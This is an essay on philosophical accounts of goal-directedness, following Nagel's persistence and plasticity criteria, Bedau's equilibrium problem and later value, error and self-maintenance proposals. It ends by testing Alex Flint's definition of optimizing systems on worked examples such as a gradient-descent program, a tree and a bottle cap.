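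The biologist Ernst Mayr held the program view, on which an evolved program guides a goal-directed process towards an endpoint. He was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that an animal's learning can modify. Nagel found the idea of an open program obscure. He also argued that some programmed processes, such as the knee reflex, are not goal-directed. Suppes explains in his *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that the reflex lacks persistence. If somebody holds the leg down, the reflex does not raise it in another way. Mayr also wanted to exclude merely automatic processes, but Nagel thought that this rule, applied consistently, would exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr considered goal-directed.

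Nagel's main objection was that we can't observe the program. People judge that a salmon or a kidney is goal-directed without observing a program inside it, so their judgement must rest on something else. Nagel trusted these judgements and concluded that goal-directedness should be defined in terms of behaviour.

Okasha replies that Nagel confuses how we recognise a thing with what it is. People recognised gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons, but having 79 protons in each nucleus is what makes it gold. In the same way, we might recognise goal-directedness by watching behaviour even if what makes a process goal-directed is an internal program. Persistence and plasticity could therefore be excellent evidence of goal-directedness without being what it consists in, so Nagel cannot get from the way we identify goals to a definition of having one.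 This reply does not vindicate Mayr, whose reliance on genetic programs Okasha finds questionable.

The program view and the system-property view are also compatible, as Suppes observed in 1980. A program might make an organism persistent and plastic. The views conflict only about systems that have a program or these properties but not both, such as a programmed reflex that nothing corrects, or a mechanism that compensates without following instructions.

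### What orthogonality requires

Nagel's third requirement was Sommerhoff's orthogonality. Nagel took this to mean that, within certain limits, any value of one variable is compatible with any values of the others at the same moment.

A poor choice of variables shows why Nagel needed the independence condition. Suppose that someone describes the blood by two numbers, its percentage of water and its percentage of everything else. When the water rises from 90 to 91 per cent, the rest falls from 10 to 9. One variable seems to compensate for the other only because the two percentages must add up to 100, as they would for a bucket of mud. This description is redundant, and according to Bedau, Nagel suggested that independence is a routine condition for avoiding such descriptions.

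The requirement also excludes cases like the gun recoiling on ice. Nagel's example of a system that meets it was a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that the engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam, which slows the engine down. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Nagel added that if a law of nature connected the speed to the spread, the engine would not be goal-directed.

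The kidneys and muscles pass the test in the same way. An experimenter who kept a kidney alive outside the body could make it remove 20 or 800 grams of water an hour, whatever the muscles were doing.

But in a healthy body the variables are far from independent. If a person takes in an extra 100 grams of water an hour, the two organs together remove an extra 100, as they must for the system to be persistent. A strict rule that disturbances and responses must vary independently would therefore exclude almost every system that Nagel wanted to include. After Woodfield criticised his earlier position, Nagel restricted the requirement so that the variables must be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau still finds it unclear which variables Nagel meant, and he distinguishes five possible versions of the requirement. These versions matter most for marbles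 and pendulums, which Nagel hoped to exclude.

### Searching for something that is not there

Scheffler's cat, waiting at a mousehole from which nothing comes out, is a problem for Nagel as well as for Sommerhoff. An observer discovers persistence and plasticity by watching a system reach the same result in different ways, but this cat doesn't reach any result. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories because they don't allow for failure.

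Some failures to reach a goal are harder than others for Nagel's account to handle. A homing missile that follows a decoy at least has a target it could have hit. Scientists who spend years searching for an element that does not exist also have a goal, but there is no route to it, let alone several. They cannot get feedback from the element either, just as the salmon cannot get feedback from its dried-up stream.

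Nagel too sometimes appealed to what the system would have done. He wrote that if more or less water had entered the blood, the kidneys, muscles or skin would have adjusted. These organs need to adjust little while a person sits in a cool room all afternoon without drinking, but they could still compensate if the amount of water changed.

Such conditionals are difficult to state so that they are true in the right cases. Tugby imagines that the cat's owner would have offered it some salmon just when a mouse appeared. The cat would have turned to the salmon, so it is false that the cat would have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one.

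Adding "provided that the cat's goal does not change" would put the word "goal" in the definition of a goal. Adding "in ideal conditions" has a similar problem, because we would have to know the cat's goal to say which conditions are ideal. A more promising repair, which Tugby adapts from David Lewis's work on dispositions, is to suppose that the cat's psychological and physical state stays the same long enough to complete the hunt. This deals with the salmon, which changes what the cat wants, but not with obstacles outside the animal, such as confusing shadows that make a hunting bird miss. Nobody could list all the possible obstacles, and if we define an obstacle as anything that prevents success, the conditional says only that the cat would succeed unless something stopped it.

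Philosophers had similar trouble with dispositions, properties such as fragility that concern what a thing is apt to do. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire with a device that switches off the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live until it is touched, yet no current would flow on contact, so "live" cannot simply mean that current would flow if a conductor touched the wire.

Tugby uses this parallel to propose that goal-directedness is a kind of disposition, namely the power of a complex system to bring about a certain outcome from various starting points and despite various disturbances. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a cat can have the power to catch a mouse without ever using it. On this view, the conditionals are usually true because the cat has the power, so an odd situation in which one of them is false does not show that the cat lacks it.

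This is a good answer for the cat, and it fits the way biologists reason. Even if the water in a person's blood needs no correcting at a given moment, biologists can tell that the kidneys are able to regulate it from observations at other times and of other people. Similarly, the evidence about this cat comes from occasions when mice did appear.

But if having a disposition just means that certain conditionals are true, the salmon and the shadows are still counterexamples. Tugby avoids this by treating a power as a basic property that is directed at its outcome whether or not the outcome occurs. Nagel wanted to explain goals without assuming that anything in nature is directed at an outcome, so he would have to give up that aim to accept Tugby's solution.

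It also doesn't clearly account for the scientists. Tugby admits that impossible goals may be a problem for his view, because it is hard to see how anyone could have a power to do what cannot be done. The scientists' goal was to find this particular element, and they have no power to do that, though they may have a general power to find elements and be using it in vain.

### One behaviour and several possible goals

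The crouching cat could as easily be after a bird as a mouse, an instance of what Scheffler called the difficulty of multiple goals. Asking what the cat would have done in other circumstances can make this difficulty worse. If someone had put down a bowl of cream, the cat would have gone to it, so by the same reasoning it was crouching in order to get cream.

We can rule out cream as the cat's goal by asking what crouching makes more likely. A cat that keeps still beside a mousehole is more likely to catch a mouse than a cat asleep upstairs, but no more likely to get cream. This does not help with another of Tugby's examples, a baby crying in the night, because crying makes milk, play and a cuddle all more likely. The parents can offer each of them and see which one stops the crying. If they sleep through it, Tugby argues, the problem is more than our not knowing the baby's goal. If a goal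 is just a pattern in behaviour, and the behaviour fits three goals equally well, it is hard to see what could make one of them the baby's real goal.

The blood example is ambiguous in the same way. Every adjustment in the table that keeps the water at 90 per cent also keeps the total weight of the blood at 5,000 grams, so the system could be regulating either. An experimenter could find out which by adding 50 grams of dissolved protein. The body would then have to raise the water to 4,950 grams to restore the percentage, or lower it to 4,450 grams to restore the weight. (Real bodies regulate both concentration and volume, so the result might be a compromise.) The conditionals are therefore different for the two goals, and the ambiguity remains only because the right disturbance hasn't been tried.

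Disturbing a system will not reveal its goal if the system reliably misses it. Tugby reports an example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring of a bird of prey that means to kill its victims but always only wounds them, however an experimenter varies the conditions. Bedau makes the related point that if persistence and plasticity were enough for goal-directedness, defective systems would be directed at the wrong goal. If a patient's kidneys and muscles held the water content of the blood at 87 per cent and restored it after every drink, a doctor would say that they were failing to keep it at 90, but they would pass the tests of persistence and plasticity for keeping it at 87.

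Nagel did require a goal state to be distinctive of the system, and 90 per cent, unlike 87, is distinctive of human blood. But if that makes 90 per cent the goal, the patient's goal depends on what other people's bodies do. Fred Adams proposed instead that something inside a system represents its goal, as the position of the dial does in a thermostat. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. Even if it does, Adams's proposal might not support the doctor's answer about the patient, because if the level of some hormone plays the part of the dial, the disease may have changed that level so that it represents 87 per cent.

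## A marble in a bowl and the equilibrium problem

Nagel hoped that orthogonality would exclude objects that merely settle down, such as a marble in a bowl. If someone flicks the marble up the side, it rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. It behaves persistently and plastically, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such objects the "equilibrium problem". He argues that the marble has no goal because there is no value in what it does, so no condition on how a system works will solve the problem.

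### Why the marble passes

Let *x* be the marble's distance from the lowest point. Near the bottom of a round bowl the slope steepens in proportion to *x*, so gravity pulls the marble back with a force roughly proportional to *x*, while friction opposes its motion. If *m* is the marble's mass, *g* the strength of gravity, *R* the radius of the bowl's curve and *c* the strength of the friction, then, ignoring the marble's spin,

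$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\frac{mg}{R}x - c\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

The marble's energy of motion and height together is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \frac{mg}{2R}x^2, \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{dE}{dt} = -cv^2,$$

where *v* is its speed. The marble therefore loses energy whenever it moves. It cannot come to rest partway up, because the slope would set it moving again. It ends at the bottom from any starting point inside the rim, unless it starts fast enough to leave the bowl. That makes it plastic.

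The marble is also persistent. If someone flicks it again while it is rolling, its position and speed change, and the further the flick sends it, the harder the slope pushes it back. A fast enough flick will send it over the rim, but Nagel's definition allows for such limits. If the rim is 5 centimetres above the bottom, the marble comes back from any flick slower than about a metre a second.

A damped pendulum, which friction and air resistance gradually bring to rest, passes in the same way. Suppose a gust of wind sets it swinging and each swing is a fifth narrower than the one before. After ten swings, its swing is about a tenth as wide as it was at first, whatever the strength or direction of the gust.

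A steady disturbance displaces both the marble and the water content of the blood, and the difference in how much error remains is one of degree. A fan blowing across the bowl holds the marble partway up the side, where the push of the air equals the pull of the slope. A steady disturbance to the blood leaves a smaller error, since the kidneys work faster only while the water content is slightly too high.

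Bedau lists the endless swinging of a frictionless pendulum among the equilibrium states that a system restores. This seems to be a mistake, because a push would permanently change the width of the swing, with no friction to remove the extra energy. His argument doesn't depend on this example, though.

### A concept that fits too much

Nagel admitted that persistence and plasticity are present in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. Hot coffee cools to room temperature, a pond becomes flat again after someone throws in a stone, and a compass needle swings back to north. If all such processes were goal-directed, Nagel wrote, the concept "would not be differentiating" and would therefore be superfluous.

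This is slightly too strong. A ball on a level table stays wherever somebody pushes it, so the concept would still distinguish the marble in the bowl from the ball on the table. But physicists already describe that difference without the word "goal", by calling the marble's equilibrium stable.

The problem was more pressing for Nagel because he denied that teleological explanation gives biology a subject matter of its own. As *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* explains, he pointed out that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological language, using principles on which some quantity takes its minimum or maximum value. Physicists' search for stable states also resembles biologists' arguments about persistence. Given these similarities, Nagel needed to explain why a kidney has a goal and a marble does not.

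### Adding variables and forces

He answered that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent. Bedau works through several versions of this answer, each later one meant to repair the one before it.

The simplest version requires at least two independent variables. Bedau accepts that this excludes an ideal marble and an ideal pendulum, which is generous, since a pendulum's position and speed can start with any combination of values. He then describes a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature. The temperature can't be worked out from the strength of gravity, so this pendulum has two independent variables. Another pendulum hangs beneath a drifting balloon, where gravity weakens as the balloon rises. The difference is only about 0.3 per cent at 10 kilometres, but the condition sets no minimum amount of variation.

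Both counterexamples succeed, as long as the band doesn't lengthen and shorten in time with the swing. If it did, it could drive the pendulum the way a child drives a playground swing. Bedau also points out that nearly all real pendulums have an extra variable of this kind, so the condition would exclude only idealised ones.

In these pendulums, however, only gravity brings the bob back, whereas in the blood example the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore the water content. So the next version requires two independent restoring forces. Bedau replies with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet fixed below it. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob to the lowest point, and either could do so alone. This counterexample succeeds too. The condition is also too strict, because a simple thermostat may have only a heater to correct the temperature.

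Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the combination of gravity and magnetism, but it would also exclude the system of kidneys and muscles, which it is supposed to include. In Bedau's description, the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water content and not to each other.

This counterexample is less secure because it depends on a simplified body. When a real brain detects that the blood is too concentrated, it makes the person thirsty and releases a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and these two responses look coordinated. The condition still fails, because a thermostat with a single heater has nothing to coordinate.

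### The governor and the broken bowl

Nagel's earlier writing suggests a different version, in which the deflecting forces must be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes every pendulum discussed so far, because the pull that brings the bob back depends on how far something has pushed it. It also excludes every working regulator, including healthy kidneys and muscles. This is Bedau's most decisive objection, because it follows from the meaning of persistence and needs no unusual example.

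Nagel's later exception, for any balance that the system itself brings about, avoids this result. It fits the Watt governor, whose arms spin on a shaft that the steam engine turns and control the steam valve through a linkage. If the arms have negligible weight, the balls at their ends hang below the hinge by a vertical distance of

$$h = \frac{g}{\omega^2},$$

where $\omega$ is the shaft's rate of turning. This is about 25 centimetres at 60 turns a minute and 18 at 70.

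So a law of nature connects the spread of the arms to the speed of the governor's shaft. But no law makes that shaft turn with the engine or the arms close the valve. Those connections exist because somebody built them, and a mechanic could undo them.

Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl. If someone smashes it or cuts off its sides, a pushed marble no longer comes back. The laws of motion determine how a marble moves on a given slope, but no law determines what the slope is. A potter could have made the bowl steeper or put a hump in the middle. The bowl's shape therefore plays the same role as the governor's linkage, and this counterexample also succeeds.

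Nagel's condition does exclude the gun that recoils on ice, since nobody could dismantle the conservation of momentum. It may also exclude a raindrop, which surface tension pulls back into a sphere after a gust flattens it, because the drop has no linkage that anyone could disconnect. But excluding the raindrop does not help Nagel, because the condition still includes the marble.

The table applies the five conditions to four of the systems.

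| Condition | Marble in a bowl | Rubber-band pendulum | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles, as Bedau describes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent restoring forces | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated restoring forces | No | No | No | No |
| Deflecting forces independent of restoring forces | No | No | No | No |
| The same, apart from a balance that the system's structure creates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

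The last two columns are identical, so no combination of these conditions can separate the magnetic pendulum from the blood.

All five conditions miss an obvious physical difference between the marble and the governor. The marble climbs back towards the middle with energy from the flick, whereas the governor's arms use a little energy to control a large supply from the boiler. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow relied on this difference when they counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplied the energy for it. Heylighen's related condition restricts goal-directedness to systems far from equilibrium. A condition of this kind would exclude the marble and the simple pendulums, though perhaps not a candle flame.

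### Does complexity make a difference?

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that in a goal-directed system the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables must not be simple and direct. Bedau replies by describing an absurd pendulum. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another one. A distant waterfall powers the magnet. The apparatus is in a gravity-free chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connections are now complex and indirect, Bedau says, but the pendulum is no more goal-directed than before.

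There is a small error here, since a balloon does not float without gravity. More seriously, Bedau has complicated the wrong part. Traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, but the traffic doesn't respond to the bob's position. When something pushes the bob aside, the magnet still pulls it back directly, so the connection that concerned Van Gulick is no more complicated than before.

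A fairer test would make that connection more complicated. Suppose a camera tracks the bob, a computer calculates how far it is from the centre, and a motor pushes it back. Many people would say that this machine is goal-directed in whatever sense a thermostat is, so Bedau's example doesn't refute Van Gulick. The camera example doesn't entirely prove him right either, because the machine might be goal-directed because it measures the error, rather than because it does so in a complicated way.

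Bedau concludes more broadly from his pendulums that adding parts or complexity can never turn a system without a goal into one with a goal. His examples do not establish this, because a series of small additions can make a large difference even when each one seems to make none. For example, adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something into a heap, but adding enough grains does.

### Accepting the marble

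Perhaps the marble should count as goal-directed, but only to a low degree. Bedau thinks that counting every equilibrium system as goal-directed is radical and contrary to common sense. But Sommerhoff and Nagel had already said that directedness comes in degrees, and Tugby notes that theories of this kind distinguish goal-directed mechanisms from others only by how complex and adaptable their behaviour is. It would be odd if such a scale had a sharp cutoff just above the marble.

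Nagel's worry that the concept is superfluous is also much weaker on this view. A concept that applies to everything is useless only if it applies equally. Every object has a temperature, but temperature is still a useful concept because some objects are hotter than others. The view can also accept Bedau's remark that merely adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. The magnet makes the pendulum return from slightly harder pushes, so the pendulum ranks slightly higher on the scale.

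It is hard to say what the scale measures. If it measures the range of starting points, a boulder on the side of a valley a kilometre wide may outrank a missile that can follow its target for only a few hundred metres. Counting the kinds of disturbance a system can overcome gives a better ranking. The marble returns after a push, but a pebble on the slope stops it, just as a card stopped William James's iron filings. A thirsty dog can still get to its water if someone carries it away, shuts a door or moves the bowl. However, this measure is only as objective as the decision about what counts as one kind of disturbance.

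On balance, this response seems better than Bedau allows. It keeps the criteria testable, and though it requires a claim about marbles that sounds strange, that claim leads to no false predictions about them.

### Whether anyone is interested

Another response is that a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only if its result interests somebody. Bedau raises three objections. This condition implies that there were no goal-directed systems before there were people. Some undiscovered organisms surely have goals that will never interest anyone. And caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

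One could answer the first two objections by requiring only that the result be of a kind that would interest an observer, if there were one. But this weaker condition no longer excludes the marble, because many physicists have been interested in it. So the third objection is the one that matters, and it succeeds.

Nagel himself suspected that the same system may count as goal-directed from one perspective but not from another, and this view is more defensible. A perspective in his sense includes what we know and assume about a system. People who stopped regarding falling stones as goal-directed had learned some physics, but their interest in stones may not have changed.

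### Bedau's condition of value

Bedau's own proposal is that an equilibrium system is not genuinely goal-directed if keeping its equilibrium is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine, while a pendulum can come to rest without doing anyone any good. He says that something is good for a thing only if three conditions hold:

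1. The thing has interests of its own.
2. Its good does not depend on how much anybody else values it.
3. What is good for it promotes those interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense. The vortex in a draining bath also needs water, but water is not good for it, because a vortex cannot be better or worse off.

Bedau tests his proposal by giving the marble a use. He imagines an animal that uses a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ to keep its balance, and people who put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but its movement now benefits someone and contributes to a goal. He adds that merely placing the bowl inside a larger system would not have this effect, since a complex solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system and still have no goals.

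This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Bedau claims only that the marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system, and a part can have a function without having a goal. A stag's antlers, for example, have a function but no goal. The animal that keeps its balance is itself persistent and plastic, because it shifts its weight when it tips. The solar system has no comparable mechanism, so the comparison does not isolate value as what the solar system lacks.

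Value may not be necessary either. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which pursues innocent victims against its designer's intentions, need not benefit anybody. In a note, Bedau allows that it may be enough for somebody to have believed the system was valuable or intended it to be. This would cover a useless but well-meant machine, but it does not clearly cover the weapon, because nobody wanted it to pursue these people.

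A different problem arises if a gambler has bet that the marble will return to the bottom. Its return then benefits him, so the marble meets Bedau's condition. Bedau can avoid calling the marble goal-directed, because he says only that value is necessary, not sufficient. But then his condition does not exclude this marble, and he needs a further account of which benefits count.

The patient whose kidneys and muscles hold the blood at 87 per cent water is harmed by that level, so the condition of value gives a reason to deny that it is the organs' goal. But the condition does not make 90 per cent the goal, because the organs do not tend towards it. If both value and persistence are necessary, the organs seem to have no goal at all, whereas a doctor would say that they are failing to reach one.

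Bedau accepts that his proposal may mean giving up a purely descriptive account. He thinks the loss is smaller than it sounds, because a botanist can investigate whether a plant is healthy. But disturbing a system would no longer be enough to tell whether it is goal-directed, because a marble and bowl used as an instrument would respond to every push in the same way as an identical pair forgotten in a cupboard.

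### Making mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, also think that persistence and plasticity miss something essential, but they think it is the possibility of error. In their view, a goal-directed action can be right or wrong, early or late, too weak or too strong. They call this normativity and distinguish it from intentions, consciousness and value judgements. For example, a blood clot should form when a vessel tears and not at other times. A clot that forms when it should not can block an artery, and a person whose blood fails to clot after a tear may bleed to death.

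Mistakes are possible, they argue, because living things respond to markers, physical signs of the conditions that matter. The platelets that start a clot respond to a repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, rather than to the injury itself. Platelets reliably come into contact with collagen when a vessel is damaged, but a technician can also make them clump by adding collagen to a blood sample that contains no wound.

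The marble does not seem to respond to a sign of anything. It cannot set off too early or by mistake, and if a pebble stops it halfway down, it has not misjudged where the bottom is. This difference is promising because an experimenter can test for it by separating a sign from what it normally indicates. It would also group the thermostat with the platelets as systems that respond to signs, because a candle under the sensor makes the heater switch off in a cold room.

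The difference is not perfectly sharp. The slope under the marble usually leads to the bottom, but a dent halfway up can trap the marble, so someone might call the slope a marker and the dent a false marker. That description seems strained because the slope itself moves the marble, whereas three amino acids do not close a wound.

Markers also don't establish where the standard comes from. The clumping in the technician's sample is out of place only because clots are supposed to stop bleeding and keep the animal alive. Hill and colleagues focus on survival goals, for which the standard is fairly uncontroversial. For a thermostat they would need another standard, most obviously what its owner wants.

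### Systems that keep themselves going

Organizational theories of life derive the standard for what a system ought to do from the system's own survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe an organism as a system that uses energy to rebuild the structures that direct its energy. The heart ought to pump because the liver, lungs and veins rely on pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart relies on them in turn. It also ought to pump at a certain rate, since a slower rate would harm the other organs.

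The marble fails this test. Its return to the bottom does nothing to maintain the bowl, which would last just as long without the marble.

A candle flame is harder to exclude. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so the flame helps to keep itself going. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish relatively simple structures that persist on a flow of energy, such as vortices, from living systems, which produce their own parts and actively separate themselves from their surroundings, for example with a membrane. They acknowledge that critics dispute this distinction. They also require behaviour to begin in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or change strategy on the way, and to end in a way that makes sense, for instance because the animal recognises success or coherently gives up. A marble could at best compensate for disturbances.

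In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) reach a similar position while asking what makes something an agent. They consider persistence and return to an attractor insufficient for agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in a stable or recurrent way, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve agency for systems that also anticipate. Their definition of goal-directedness is less demanding and requires only maintenance biased towards keeping the system viable, but the marble does not meet it either.

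Self-maintenance excludes too much as a solution to the equilibrium problem. A Watt governor does not make or repair its own arms, and a homing missile destroys itself when it succeeds. Nagel was looking for what such machines have in common with kidneys, so a condition that excludes them does not answer his question. Some animal behaviour is also a problem for the condition. A Pacific salmon swims up its home river, spawns and dies, and this last journey does not maintain the fish. Barandiaran and Rama allow that behaviour can maintain a web of habits as well as a body, but the salmon's habits end with its life. The journey could still help maintain the salmon's lineage, but then the self-maintaining system would be the lineage rather than the fish.

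Self-maintenance is more convincing as an account of whose goal a system has. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a user or designer assigns a thermostat's function from outside, whereas a living thing's parts help keep it in existence. The owner of a house may choose 20 degrees for reasons unrelated to the thermostat's survival, but the thermostat still corrects the temperature when someone opens a window.

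## A square-root program, a tree and a bottle cap as tests of the basin definition

Philosophers added most of these conditions to exclude the marble, but the definition in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) includes it. Flint, who works on AI safety, argues that a computer program solving a mathematical problem and a team of people building a house are both optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction into a smaller target set, and it keeps this tendency even if perturbed on the way. For example, if someone knocks down a wall of the house, the builders rebuild it.

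Flint thinks only some optimizing systems are goal-directed agents, so he does not offer this as a definition of having a goal. But the definition consists mostly of persistence and plasticity, along with the requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin. Testing it can therefore show what those two criteria include when stated exactly.

### Overwriting the square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that looks for a number *x* that makes $(x^2-2)^2$ as small as possible. The square root of 2, about 1.4142, is one such number. The program uses gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill by an amount proportional to the slope at that point.

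The slope is $4x(x^2-2)$. Flint moves the guess by 0.001 times the slope, which takes hundreds of steps. With 0.05 instead, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.05 \times 4x(x^2-2) = x - 0.2x(x^2-2).$$

If the first guess is 1, the next estimate is $1 - 0.2 \times (1-2) = 1.2$. The table shows two runs. In the second, somebody overwrites the estimate with 2 just after the third step.

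| Step | Undisturbed run | Disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 1.3929, overwritten with 2.0000 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 1.2000 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 1.3344 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.3929 |
| 7 | 1.4142 | 1.4096 |
| 8 | 1.4142 | 1.4133 |
| 9 | 1.4142 | 1.4140 |
| 10 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 |

The disturbance adds three steps to the run and does not change the answer. (By coincidence, the estimate after 2 is 1.2 again, so the second run repeats estimates it has already produced.) Most programs would not recover like this. Overwriting a variable while a web server is handling a request would probably crash the server or produce a wrong page.

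Flint is wrong to say that the first guess can be any number. From −1, the estimate goes to the negative square root, which makes the expression just as small. From 0 it never moves, because the slope there is zero. From 4 it goes to −7.2, then to about 65, then to about −54,000. With Flint's smaller steps, the estimate still diverges from any start beyond about 22. This doesn't refute his definition, because he also says that every basin has a rim. But an observer has to work out where the rim is, even for a program of a few lines.

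The program also recovers only from changes to its estimate. If somebody set the step size to 1, the estimate would never settle. Flint nevertheless insists that the system is the whole physical computer, because an estimate does not improve by itself. His target set is every arrangement of the computer's atoms in which the right memory cells hold the square root of 2.

### A tree, a bottle, a billiard table and a satellite

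For the tree, Flint imagines a sealed region 100 metres across that contains soil, air and one tree. The target set is every arrangement of atoms in which the tree has grown as large as it can. The basin includes everything from a seed in the ground to a nearly full-grown tree. If someone strips off leaves or saws off a branch, the tree grows new ones and ends up in a different arrangement in the target set. Flint adds that a tree cut at the base will sprout a new trunk. Hazels and willows do this, but most pines die.

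The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, who pointed out that some definitions of optimization would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water inside a bottle when the water could otherwise be anywhere. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone takes a drop out of the bottle, the cap does nothing to bring it back, so the only states that lead to a full bottle are those in which the bottle is already full.

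A scientist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, thought that Flint had excluded the bottle by his choice of basin, since he could have started with water anywhere in the room. She imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out, so that every molecule in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle. She concluded that the behaviour should settle the question, rather than the sizes someone assigns to the two sets. That seems right, and a bottle with an ordinary cap still fails the test, because water that starts outside it stays outside.

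Flint also offers a billiard table and a satellite as systems that fail the definition. On a billiard table with the balls in motion, moving one ball changes where they all come to rest, so Flint says the table has no robustness. But friction stops the balls however hard somebody hits them, so the table passes if the target set is every arrangement in which the balls are still.

A satellite fails because a nudge puts it into a new orbit, and it does not tend to return to the old one. Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, but his first verdict was correct. The Johns Hopkins scientist noticed that a different target set reverses this verdict too. Air resistance slowly brings a low satellite down, so it tends to end up as wreckage on the ground. If thrusters hold it in its orbit, the orbit is the target set and air resistance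 is a perturbation. But if someone takes the wreckage as the target set instead, the thrusters are the perturbation.

| System | Flint's target set | Passes? | Another target set | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Any full-grown tree | Yes | One exact pattern of branches | No |
| Capped bottle | All the water inside | No | The cap's own shape, when someone squeezes it gently | Yes |
| Billiard table | One arrangement of the balls | No | Any arrangement with the balls at rest | Yes |
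| Low satellite without thrusters | Its present orbit | No | Wreckage on the ground | Yes |

So these verdicts are about a system together with a target set. Whether a billiard table is an optimizing system depends on the target set, just as whether Paris is far depends on the starting point.

### Whether a liver earns money

Filan's other puzzle was whether the liver is an optimizer of its owner's income, since people cannot earn money without one. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, but that there may be no answer to which part does the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

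Filan replied that his question does have an answer, which is no. He thinks a liver is clearly an optimizer, but of the things that livers do. Persistence supports him. If somebody's pay falls, they may look for another job, but their liver does nothing to make up the loss. If a surgeon removes half of the liver, the rest grows until the organ is roughly its old size. The liver is persistent with respect to its size but not to income, and disturbing each is enough to find this out.

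In the same discussion, Rohin Shah suggested a way to credit one part of a system with solving a task. The part qualifies if adding it to its surroundings turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task. This test still wrongly counts a liver as solving the task of earning money, because giving a liver to someone without one restores their ability to earn. Shah saw a similar problem with accounting software, which tends towards correct accounts only when it has an accountant. He thought it might help to require that the system also withstand any change in what the human does.

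### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three further properties Flint uses to describe optimizing systems. It measures how many kinds of disturbance a system can undergo without losing its tendency, and how large each can be. A self-driving car can recover from being moved to another part of the road, but perhaps not from a change to the memory that holds its code. The hand-worked version of the square-root program is robust only to changes in its estimate, and it recovers if the new estimate is between 0 and about 2.6.

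Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it acts on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a tree has no such division. The tree's DNA is not a separate optimizer, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and altering it in a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth. Natural selection may explain why the tree is like this, but it is not part of the tree.

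Flint observes that dualistic systems tend to be fragile in the part that does the optimizing. A robot may cope with a vase in an unexpected place but stop working if one wire breaks. A commenter objected that a well-built AI would survive the loss of a server, and Flint agreed that the fragility is a feature of present designs. A dualistic system can therefore be robust in both parts.

A system is retargetable if a very small change can give it a different target set while leaving it just as robust. If the 2 in the square-root program is replaced with a 3, the program converges on 1.7321, the square root of 3, and still recovers when somebody overwrites the estimate. In the format that computers normally use for such numbers, 2 and 3 differ by a single binary digit. Changing where a marble settles in a bowl takes a larger change, because somebody would have to reshape the bowl.

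Flint considers the tree an intermediate case, since changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all of its cells at once. But every tree begins as one cell, and a change to that cell's DNA is copied into all the others. A tree is therefore easier to retarget at the one-cell stage than after it has grown.

### Goals as attractors

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen reached a similar idea by asking what the older criteria have in common. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor and argues that this explains equifinality, plasticity, persistence and negative feedback.

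The argument starts from the basin, where every state leads to the attractor. Different starting points therefore have the same end, which is equifinality. The system takes a different path from each starting point, which makes it plastic. If a perturbation moves the system to another state in the basin, it still reaches the attractor, which is persistence. Since the system comes back after straying, its own later changes must on balance reduce the deviation, and this is negative feedback.

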